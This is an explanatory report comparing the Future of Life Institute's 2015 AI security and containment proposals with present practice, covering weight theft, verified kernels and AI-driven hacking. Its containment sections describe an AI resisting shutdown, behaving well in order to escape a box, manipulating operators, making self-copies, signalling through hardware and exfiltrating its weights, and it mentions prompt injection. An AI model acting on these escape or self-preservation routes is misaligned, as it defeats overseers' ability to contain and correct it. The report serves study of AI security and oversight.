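# AI security and containment: the 2015 proposals compared with today's practice

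## What the 2015 documents meant by security and containment

AI security means protecting artificial intelligence systems from people who want to steal, corrupt or misuse them. In a wider sense, it also covers protecting everyone else from an AI system that misbehaves, which researchers call containment. Protecting AI systems extends computer security to a new kind of software, but containment has fewer precedents because the potential attacker is a program that its own operators built and chose to run. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, included both in the list of research priorities it attached to an open letter on AI in January 2015.

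Most current AI systems are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs are right, and those numbers hold what the model has learned. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without the consent or knowledge of the company that trained it.

Developers now use "agent" to mean an AI model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. An agent can delete a file or send a message, whereas a plain chatbot can only suggest doing so. Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a program can reach only the files, devices and network connections that the operator has opened to it. A sandbox is often a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. In 2015, writers on AI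 risk used "container" or "box" to mean much the same thing as a sandbox.

### The letter, the priorities document and the survey

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks on the future of AI. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists three big results of the meeting: the open letter, the research priorities document, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for research grants.

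The letter, titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) on the Future of Life Institute's website, is only four paragraphs long. Its signatories recommend more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explain that the systems must do what people want. The letter mentions computer security once, in a list of disciplines that would have to contribute. More than 8,000 people signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever. The letter refers readers to an attachment for anything more specific.

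That attachment, the 2015 priorities document, is Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute. They drafted it with major input from János Kramár and Richard Mallah and comments from people at the conference. The version attached to the letter is dated 23 January 2015. *AI Magazine* printed a lightly revised version in its last issue of that year, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is a copy of that article. The passages on security are nearly identical in both versions.

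The third text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (the 2015 research survey), is much longer and has no named author. People around the institute wrote it by taking most of the priorities document and adding lists of open questions under its headings. They also drew on a technical agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligning advanced AI with human interests, and on project ideas from Kramár, Mallah, Tegmark, Jim Babcock and Steve Greidinger. The priorities document was for the AI research community at large, but the survey was for people who might apply for funding. In its introduction, they hoped that "potential grantees" would also suggest relevant topics missing from the list. The survey has more than three pages on containment, compared with one paragraph by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark in the priorities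 document.

The survey is undated. The Future of Life Institute's web page for it, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2016), is dated 25 January 2016, but that is almost certainly the date the page was posted. The same site gives 28 October 2015 for both the January 2015 open letter and the press release about the grants, Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, whose own dateline is 1 July. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that paid for part of the programme, the institute called for proposals in the first half of 2015, which is when a guide for applicants such as the survey would have made most sense.

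The survey's wording also suggests an early date. In January, the priorities document had a garbled clause about how responsibility for autonomous weapons should "be distributed". The authors had fixed it by the time the magazine printed the document, but the survey has the garbled version. The survey also lacks a remark about the physicist Leo Szilard that the authors added for the magazine. "Potential grantees" could in principle mean applicants to a later round, since the institute still had about $4 million of Musk's money to give away after July. Even so, the best estimate for the survey's date is the first half of 2015, probably early in that period.

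### Verification, validity, security and control

The priorities document has a short-term and a long-term half. The short-term half covers economics, then law and ethics, then computer science. It is in the computer science part that security appears, as one of four headings. Russell and colleagues arrived at the four by asking in what different ways an AI system may fail to perform as its makers want:

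- Verification is the problem of proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity is the problem of making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not still behave in unwanted ways. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security is the problem of preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".
- Control is the problem of keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

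*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* concerns intelligent agents, broadly defined as "systems that perceive and act in some environment", and uses a robot vacuum cleaner as one of its examples. A verification theorem about such a machine has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even when the theorem holds, the robot can behave badly, because the assumptions φ may be false of the actual house or the requirement ψ may be a bad one. A robot that must clean up as much dirt as possible, and that can empty its own container, will dump the same dirt and clean it up again forever, which is a failure of validity. It would be a failure of security if a stranger took over the robot through its network connection, and a failure of control if the owner could not switch it off or change its instructions.

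In the definition of security, "intentional" excludes accidents and ordinary bugs, unless somebody exploits them, and "unauthorized" excludes the owner and anyone else with a right to give the system orders. The 2015 research survey's table of contents describes security as the question of how to prevent unauthorized *access*, but "manipulation" covers more than access. For example, an attacker who plants misleading examples in a system's training data has manipulated the system without ever logging in.

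### Security in the short term

The three-paragraph short-term passage on security begins with attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can try to get into a system or make it misbehave. Russell and colleagues expected AI systems to make up a growing share of that surface as the systems took on more critical jobs. They also thought attackers would probably use AI and machine learning.

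Low-level software consists of the operating systems and basic programs on which everything else runs. Russell and colleagues tied its security closely to verification, since an attacker at this level typically gets in through a bug. Their example was SAFE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which aimed to build a computer whose hardware and software together enforce rules about what each piece of data may do. Engineers can use such a system to build memory safety, which stops a program from reading or overwriting memory it should not access, and fault isolation, which keeps a failure in one component from spreading to others. Russell and colleagues thought that systems like SAFE could greatly reduce flaws like two found in 2014, Heartbleed, which let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and keys, and the "Bash" bug, which let them run their own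 commands on other people's machines. Some flaws would remain, because a proof is only as strong as the assumptions behind it. They proposed using such systems first in safety-critical applications, where the benefit would justify the cost.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also said that machine learning could help defenders detect intrusions, analyse malicious software, and examine the code of other programs for exploitable weaknesses. It added that cyberattacks between states and private actors might become a risk factor for harm from AI systems in the near future, and gave this as a reason to study how to prevent them.

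The last topic is trust between machines. An AI system on a network receives data and requests from other systems, some of which may be faulty or hostile, and it has to decide which to believe. The 2015 documents point to two existing lines of work on this problem. In statistical trust establishment, which researchers had tried out on wireless sensor networks, a device judges its neighbours by their past behaviour. Computational reputation models are a broader family of methods for estimating from past dealings how far to rely on another party.

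All of this fits the definition, since it involves a system that works as intended and an outsider who wants to subvert it.

### Containers and attacks from within

The long-term half of the priorities document is about systems that might learn as broadly as people do and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues claimed only that the probability of such systems was not negligible, not that they were near, and compared the research to home insurance. The security passage opens with the question of whether AI will make security easier or harder overall, and Russell and colleagues leaned cautiously towards easier. It then covers problems that only very capable systems would pose.

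The main proposal is that, if the problems of validity and control remain unsolved, it may be useful to build "containers" for AI systems that could behave badly in a less restricted setting. The proposal cites a 2012 article by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who also signed the letter. A container in this sense is a second line of defence. It limits what a system can reach when nobody has been able to guarantee that the system has the right goals or that its operators can correct it later.

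The 2015 documents treated the question of why a system might push against such limits as part of control. A system that selects whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. It has a similar reason to acquire information, resources and freedom of action, which help with almost any task. None of this requires malice or anything like human ambition. On this argument, a capable system with a harmless-sounding goal could still treat the container as an obstacle.

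Russell and colleagues suggested that if containing AI in general proved prohibitively difficult, a particular system and its container could be designed in parallel, an idea they took from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Unlike a general-purpose container, which has to hold any program, a container for one known design can allow for that design's strengths and weaknesses, and engineers can change either the system or the container to suit the other. Russell and colleagues expected help from anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that departs from a system's normal pattern, and from automated exploit-checkers, which search for usable weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Under the heading of control, they also called for secure test-beds for trying out systems at various levels of capability.

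The passage ends with the observation that security research would have to cover attacks from "within" a system as well as attacks by outsiders. This stretches the short-term definition a good deal, because the unauthorized party in the short-term passages is a person or an organisation. In a container, the possible attacker is the AI system, which its operators have authorized to run.

The contributors to the 2015 research survey repeated this passage and then went further than its "if". Even where people appear to have dealt with validity and control, they wrote, additional safeguards would still be appropriate while studying any potential superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than humans at practically every cognitive task. They also described the worst case that they had in mind, in which every aspect of the AI's operation serves goals alien to ours. Against an opponent of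 that kind they divided containment into five areas of research:

- Software containment covers programs that can "box" an AI and monitor it, with existing virtual machines and the sandbox of the Java programming language as candidates for red teams to attack.
- Psychological containment deals with the risk that the AI manipulates its human users into letting it out or giving it influence, and includes the screening and surveillance of operators.
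- Hardware containment concerns the ways in which an AI on a disconnected computer might still send signals to the outside, for instance through radio waves, vibrations or tiny changes in the machine's power use.
- Tripwires are automatic checks that detect a breakout in progress or about to start, from signs such as unexpected use of memory or bandwidth, and trigger a response such as shutting the system down.
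- Detecting intent to deceive means reading a system's beliefs and goals from the outside, because a system with bad goals might behave well in the container precisely in order to get out of it.

The contributors thought this last area was perhaps more important than containment itself. The operators will eventually want to use the system for something, and its answers will then affect the world, however well it is contained.

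### What the 2015 grants paid for

The institute turned the priorities into a grant programme within months. According to Open Philanthropy, Dewey, one of the three authors, was closely involved in running the call for proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. The institute received almost 300 proposals. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced on 1 July that 37 teams would receive about $7 million over three years.

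The Future of Life Institute's annual report itemises funding for 32 research projects, $1.5 million for a research centre at Oxford, and four grants for conferences and education. The amounts add up to $6,704,830. The institute's round figures differ, with $7.1 million in the same report and $6.5 million on the programme's web page.

One of the 37 grants was for security. Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne received $98,532, about 1.5 percent of the total, for "Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems". The project abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, describes software tools for testing how well a learning system withstands tampering with its data. It covers evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong, and poisoning attacks, in which the attacker alters the training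 data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

Rubinstein planned to treat both evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems. For evasion, the problem is roughly to find the input x that minimises L(f(x), t), where f is the model, t is the output the attacker wants, and L measures how far the model's actual output is from t. The input must come from a set X of inputs that the attacker could plausibly submit. He chose to solve these problems with projected subgradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes a small change to x to reduce L, then moves x back to the nearest point in X if it has strayed outside. For poisoning, the program varies the training data instead of x. It can get the slopes it needs to choose each change by automatic differentiation, which computes them directly from the model's code, so nobody has to derive them by hand for each new system.

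*AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (Kumar, 2016) gives an example from face recognition. Rubinstein's group altered a picture of one face so that a recognition program mistook it for another, although the two look nothing alike to a person. He called this a mimicry attack. The group's tool for such attacks was for companies and government agencies, which could run it against their own systems and retrain them where it succeeded. Rubinstein did not expect the tool to remove the attacker's advantage, since an attacker needs to find only one weak point and a defender has to cover them all.

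No project on the list has a container, a box or a sandbox in its title, and none of the published abstracts proposes building one. The closest is "Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents", for which Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge received $50,000. His one-year study was to examine a layer of AI agents that only watch other AI agents and report unusual or undesirable activity, possibly by setting traps for those that misbehave. It was also to consider whether the watchers should be allowed to act against offenders. The idea is close to the survey's tripwires, but the study was preliminary, a literature review with some simple models. Weller's and Rubinstein's grants total $148,532, or 2.2 percent of the money.

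Two larger grants relate indirectly to the subject. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 for work that included anomaly detection, one of the techniques that Russell and colleagues had recommended for containment. But his aim was for AI systems to notice situations that their designers had not foreseen, and then to act cautiously or ask a person for help. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who also received $200,000, studied how trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets, and looked for weaknesses in the markets rather than in the algorithms. The list of winners does not show whether few people applied for money to work on containment or the reviewers preferred other proposals.

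## Deciding what to protect and from whom

Before choosing defences, security engineers usually write a threat model, which is a statement of what they want to protect (the asset), who might attack it (the adversary), and by what routes the adversary could reach it.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to read X-rays. Someone could copy the patients' scans, falsify the model's answers or knock the service offline, so the scans, the answers and the service are all assets. The adversary might be a criminal gang abroad or a technician with a grudge. The gang has to find a flaw in the hospital's software or trick somebody out of a password, but the technician can log in. Encrypting the hospital's disks would prevent a burglar from reading a stolen one, but it wouldn't stop the technician. Engineers can't tell whether encryption is worthwhile until they have named their adversary.

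### Assets and adversaries in the 2015 documents

Russell and colleagues give the parts of a threat model in the security passages of the priorities document, though they did not write one out. In the short-term half, the assets are the critical systems that AI would come to run. Elsewhere in the document they mention autonomous vehicles, weapons and trading systems. The adversaries are hackers, some working for states, who get in through bugs or false messages from other machines. In the long-term half, the asset is the world outside the container and the adversary is the AI system inside it.

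In the security passages, the AI system is either the target of an attack or the attacker, never something that someone might steal. The document's definition of security may partly explain this, because it emphasizes manipulation, and copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* came closer. Its section on containment raised the concern that an AI might make "self-copies" or persuade a person to give it more of them. This involves copying the model, but the AI does the copying and the harm is that it escapes.

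Two other questions in the survey, both outside its security sections, bear on theft. Under forecasting, the contributors asked how well secrecy scales in innovative projects. They proposed studying past cases, including the Manhattan Project, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, Google's research division Google X, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. They then asked whether there could be large projects "we don't know about", so they were thinking of an observer who wants to find out what others are building. Studying these cases seriously would still have raised the subject of theft, since Soviet spies took bomb designs from the Manhattan Project. Under policy, the contributors asked whether measures to reduce AI risk might include tiered security clearances and classified information. They gave this question two short sentences in a list and did not say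 which information they meant or who might want it.

The survey also touches on whether to keep know-how secret. Its contributors thought that several projects were more likely to reach very advanced AI at about the same time if developers shared more of the necessary innovations and tools. They cited one proposal that such a race would raise the risk of accidents, because no party would want to lose, and another that a balance of power would be safer, because the parties could cooperate and monitor each other. On the second view, guarding the know-how could do harm. The contributors also listed the low cost of reproducing software, in the section on economics, as a possible reason why a few firms come to dominate software markets, but they did not connect it with security.

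### Why theft was not an obvious worry

In 2015 AI developers had little worth stealing. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the main competition in image recognition, took five to six days to train on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each.

Two years later, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described the networks that won an Oxford team first place in one track of the contest and second in another. The largest had 144 million weights, which at four bytes each make a 576-megabyte file, small enough to fit on a CD. Training one network took two to three weeks on an off-the-shelf machine with four graphics cards. The team trained on the contest's own 1.3 million images and adapted its software from a publicly available toolbox. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best models online and wrote that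 networks of this type were becoming "more of a commodity" in their field. A thief who broke into their laboratory would have gained only files that were free to download or that a competent rival could reproduce in a few weeks.

OpenAI also promised to share its work when it launched on 11 December 2015, the same month in which *AI Magazine* printed the priorities document. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", including code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Several of the people involved had ties to the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, who had paid for the institute's grants, was co-chair, and two signatories of the open letter, Ilya Sutskever and Yoshua Bengio, were research director and adviser respectively. OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible",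 and keeping its best work secret would have contradicted that aim.

These facts explain the short-term half of the priorities document better than the long-term half. Russell and colleagues noted in their introduction that even small improvements in performance were becoming worth large sums of money, which is a motive for theft as well as investment. The very capable systems in the long-term half would be worth far more to a thief than an image classifier, and their builders would have little reason to expect rivals to reproduce them in three weeks. People who worried about a superintelligence sending signals through its power supply could also have worried about a rival company or a foreign government stealing it.

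### From open to guarded weights, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI moved away from open publication in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (here, the same as weights), but released only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

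OpenAI kept the weights private when it introduced GPT-3 in June 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and outsiders could use it only by sending text to OpenAI's computers and getting text back. This let OpenAI charge for each request, look for misuse and cut off customers who broke the rules. Because the weights were not free to download, OpenAI also had to protect them from theft.

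Meta tried a middle course in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models, by giving the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the files would be roughly 14 to 130 gigabytes, so even the largest would fit on a cheap portable drive.

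On a Friday in early March, somebody posted a download link for Meta's language model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through several torrents, downloads in which each recipient also passes on pieces of the file. Someone submitted a request to add a torrent link to Meta's code page. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had kept their newest models behind interfaces.

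Presumably the file came from someone Meta had approved, in which case nobody had to break in. Meta's scheme worked only as long as every recipient kept the file private, and Meta could not recall the copies after the first leak. In June, members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies given the model's "unrestrained availability". In July, Meta decided to publish the next version's weights openly.

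### The cost of a model and the size of its file

By then a leading model cost far more to train than anything from 2014. A report on protecting weights by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4 at $40 million. The two GPT-4 figures differ mostly because the $78 million assumes that the developer rents its chips at cloud prices, whereas Cottier and colleagues counted the value that the chips lost during the final training run, plus electricity. They found that using rental prices roughly doubles the estimate on average. They also estimate that buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, so a newcomer with no chips faced a much larger bill than either training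 figure.

They also found that the cost of training leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023, a model at the start of 2027, 3.8 years later, would cost 40 × 2.4^3.8, or about $1.1 billion. Costs may grow even faster, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024.

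The file has grown as well, but it remains easy to copy. RAND estimates that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many households can buy, carries a terabyte in a little over two hours. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, where one GPU-year is a graphics processor running for a year. GPT-4's file was a few thousand times larger than that of the 2014 Oxford network, and its training took roughly ten thousand times as many GPU-years or more, on much faster chips.

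A thief with the weights avoids nearly all of that expense. According to RAND, the thief still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is the structure that the designers fixed before training, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND estimates that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The weights also embody the training data and any improvements in method, so the thief benefits from both without having to obtain them separately.

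The architecture is also worth protecting, but it is harder to protect than the weights. An engineer can remember a description of it, and many employees need it for their work. Few people need to read the full weights, even though the model is in constant use, and a file of several terabytes is conspicuous when it crosses a network. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are valuable and partly because a developer has a realistic chance of defending them. Its threat model covers theft, copying and mimicry. It leaves out tampering with the model, interruptions of service and misuse by paying customers, although RAND acknowledges that these matter. It also includes top-priority operations by states, which discussions of company security often omit. A developer that publishes its weights does not need this threat model, because guarding a particular copy no longer serves a purpose.

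### Present threats beside the 2015 documents

Theft of a model's weights is one of several threats a developer now has to consider. A customer can "distil" a model by training another on its answers, which reproduces much of its ability without access to the weights. An agent that reads web pages and email can encounter text written to mislead it, an attack known as prompt injection. The table compares the priorities document and the survey on five adversaries.

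| Adversary | Asset | Route | In the 2015 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | Model weights | Breaks into the developer's network and copies the file | Omitted: both discuss break-ins only as a way to manipulate or damage systems |
| Insider | Model weights and the know-how behind them | Uses legitimate access to copy files or pass on methods | Implied: the survey proposes screening and surveillance of operators and asks about clearances |
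| Customer who distils | The model's abilities | Collects answers through the ordinary interface and trains another model on them | Omitted |
| Author of hostile text | The user's data and accounts, and anything else the agent can reach | Plants instructions in a page, message or file that the agent reads | Implied: both expect networked systems to have to decide whom to trust |
| The agent itself | Everything outside its sandbox, including stored copies of its own weights | Exploits flaws in the sandbox, sends hidden signals or persuades people to help | Named: both propose containers, and the survey mentions self-copies |

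Both entries marked "implied" are generous to the survey. Its operator is someone the AI talks into helping it. A developer today also has to consider an engineer who sells files to a competitor or gives in to threats from a foreign intelligence service. Surveillance of staff would catch some cases of each, but the survey proposes it only to counter the AI's influence.

The 2015 proposals identified the general problem behind hostile text, which is that an AI system receives material from parties it cannot vouch for. The remedies they cite judge a sender by its past behaviour, so they do little about a stranger's comment on a website with an excellent reputation. The survey also cites research showing that neural networks can misread an input after a tiny change to it, and raises the question of what new risks this would bring for agents. It places the question under control and does not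 mention an attacker who makes the change on purpose.

The five adversaries can also work together or use one another. An intelligence service can bribe an employee, or plant text that makes a company's own AI agent send out its files. An AI agent that sends its weights to an outside server, whether or not someone told it to, has to move terabytes over the same network as a human thief, so a cap on outgoing data slows both.

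## Hardening the software beneath the model

Thieves, insiders and misbehaving agents all work through ordinary software, such as an operating system or the program that manages virtual machines. A flaw in this software can let a thief in or an agent out, whatever model runs on it. To prevent such flaws, Russell and colleagues proposed formal verification in 2015, which means proving that a program meets its specification.

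### What a proof covers

A test shows that a program behaves correctly on the inputs somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every input. If C(x) is the set of things the code might do on input x, and S(x) is the set of things the specification allows, the proof has to show that C(x) lies inside S(x) for every x. A safety rule that holds for everything the specification allows then holds for the code too.

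Russell and colleagues' main example was seL4, a kernel that researchers in Australia finished verifying in 2009. A kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that decides which program may use which memory and devices. The designers of seL4 kept only the code that has to run with full privileges, about 8,700 lines of C, and moved everything else, such as drivers and file systems, into ordinary programs. The proof rules out whole classes of common error in that code, including, according to the seL4 project, buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) and memory leaks. Further proofs show that no program can read or write memory without authority.

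HACMS, a DARPA programme that Russell and colleagues also cited, applied these methods to vehicles. In a 2015 trial, hired attackers started with control of the camera software on an unmanned Boeing helicopter whose computer ran seL4, but failed to reach the flight controls. SAFE's designers instead planned a processor that attaches a label to every word of memory and checks a rule about the labels at each instruction. Because the checks happen while a program runs, they can restrain software that nobody has verified.

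seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the proofs take for granted. The hardware has to work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, have to be right because the proof leaves them out. The original proof, described in *seL4*, also took the compiler on trust, but for some processors the team has since verified the compiled code itself. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

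The seL4 proof assumes that any devices that can read and write memory directly, without going through the main processor, are absent or do not misuse that access. The seL4 developers say that engineers must therefore verify the drivers for these devices as well. This assumption is difficult to meet in AI data centres, because they contain many graphics processors and fast network cards that access memory this way, and a graphics driver contains far more code than seL4 does.

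### What would have stopped Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that web servers use to encrypt connections. A computer could check that the one at the other end was still there by sending it a short message and stating the message's length. The other computer then sent the message back. OpenSSL's programmers had forgotten to check that the stated length was no larger than the actual length. When it was larger, the reply also included whatever lay next to the message in memory, up to about 64 kilobytes.

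Trying to prove that OpenSSL itself met a specification that the reply must equal the message would have exposed the mistake, because the two differ whenever n is too large. SAFE would probably have stopped most of the damage, because the hardware could have refused to read past the end of the block that held the message. But it might not have protected old data left in that block from an earlier message.

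Running OpenSSL on seL4 would have done little to prevent the Heartbleed leak, because the library was reading its own memory, which any kernel permits. seL4 would have protected the encryption keys only if engineers had first split the server to keep them in a separate program. Passwords passing through the library would still have leaked.

The "Bash" bug, which Russell and colleagues mentioned alongside Heartbleed, let Bash run commands hidden in text that it should have treated as data. This wasn't a memory error, so memory safety would not have prevented it. A specification that forbade running such commands would have helped, and SAFE's labels might have too, if someone had written a rule against running text from the network. None of these measures stops an attacker who logs in with a stolen password.

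### Verified software in AI infrastructure

Verified code has spread since 2015, mostly in small pieces. Chrome and Firefox use it for some of their cryptography, so it helps protect many people's connections to chatbots. Open Se Cura, a Google-hosted code base for small devices that run machine learning, includes a copy of seL4. In December 2025 Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on servers with the company's Graviton5 processors. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, though, and AI developers train large models on other chips.

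Nearly all large-scale training runs on Linux, which nobody has verified as a whole. The proof of seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. At the same rate, a proof of Linux's more than 30 million lines would take roughly 70,000 person-years. A server uses only a fraction of those lines, which lowers the estimate, but a larger program also has more interactions to reason about. Switching to seL4 would not be simple either, because its proof for Intel and AMD processors covers a version without the hardware features that run virtual machines and limit devices' access to memory, and cloud servers rely on both.

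Russell and colleagues also hoped that engineers could verify the designs of AI systems themselves, if they built them from distinct modules and combined the guarantees for each into a guarantee for the whole. Large neural networks have layers, but nobody can write down what each layer is supposed to do, so there is no specification to verify it against.

### The forecast of 2015 and the argument from key length

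Russell and colleagues leaned cautiously towards the view that AI would make security easier. They weighed more complicated systems and possibly very effective AI-based attacks against better defensive tools and more reliable low-level software. They wrote that the conflict appeared to favour defenders "from a cryptographic perspective". They did not explain the phrase, but they were probably thinking of how encryption gets stronger with longer keys.

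A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, and an attacker who tries them one by one needs 2^(k−1) guesses on average. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds only slightly to the defender's. At a trillion guesses a second, a 56-bit key lasts about ten hours and a 128-bit key about 5 × 10^18 years. If AI made the attacker's computers a million times faster, the defender could cancel the gain by adding 20 bits, since 2^20 is a little over a million. If all security worked like this, progress in computing would favour the defender indefinitely.

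Cryptographers have warned against generalising from key length. *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* (Schneier, 1998) compares a cipher to a front-door lock with four pins, each with ten possible positions. That lock has 10,000 possible keys, and a fifth pin would raise the number to 100,000, but a burglar could still break a window. *Afterword by Matt Blaze* lists more than a dozen ways round a good cipher that a longer key would not prevent, including operating system bugs, user errors and the blackmail of people who hold keys.

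A defender who is likely to fix any given bug can still be unlikely to fix them all. Suppose a system has 100 exploitable flaws, and the defender has a 95 percent chance of finding and fixing each one, independently of the others. The chance of fixing all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. With a 99 percent chance per flaw, it is still only about 37 percent.

Defenders have one advantage because a finished program contains a limited number of flaws and a proper repair is permanent. A company that searches its own code with the best available tool before release leaves little for an attacker with the same tool to find. For bugs, much therefore depends on who searches first and how quickly repairs reach the computers that need them. Passwords and people are a separate problem, because searching the code will not stop an employee from being fooled.

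### Attacks carried out by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Some of the login details the agent reported did not work, so its operators still had to check its results. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that security firms usually share, which made it harder for outsiders to check its account.

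The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the same kind of ability on simulated networks. One simulates a company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, became the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts soon afterwards. The network had no human defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do to a small, poorly guarded network than of what it can do to a company with a competent security team.

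OpenAI made a stronger claim in September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of what Astra could do, not a measure of attacks that have happened.

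Criminals have started to use agents too. TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, published in October 2026, describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent did everything from breaking in to encrypting 1,300 database records. The article is by the head of a security company, who has an interest in making the threat sound urgent.

Attacks of this sort still seem rare compared with the number of flaws available. A Times Leader editorial, *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, cites Google's threat-intelligence team, which found that monthly disclosures of flaws roughly doubled in the first half of 2026 but that hackers had exploited only about 0.2 percent of them. The true share is presumably higher, since the most careful attackers go unnoticed. The editorial concludes that defenders have at least a temporary advantage. It also cites a study in which companies had fully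 fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in the previous year, so part of that advantage may just be that attackers have not yet got to the rest.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. In the final in August 2025, the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about and produced patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

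Anthropic began a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave selected companies and researchers access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself, and it publishes running totals from that search on a dashboard. The first figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list that copied them from the dashboard, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

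| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported vulnerabilities that had been patched doubled in five months, but the backlog of unpatched ones tripled. The backlog would be larger if Anthropic reported everything its models find. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that review.

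The 94.2 percent figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic also lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated one another.

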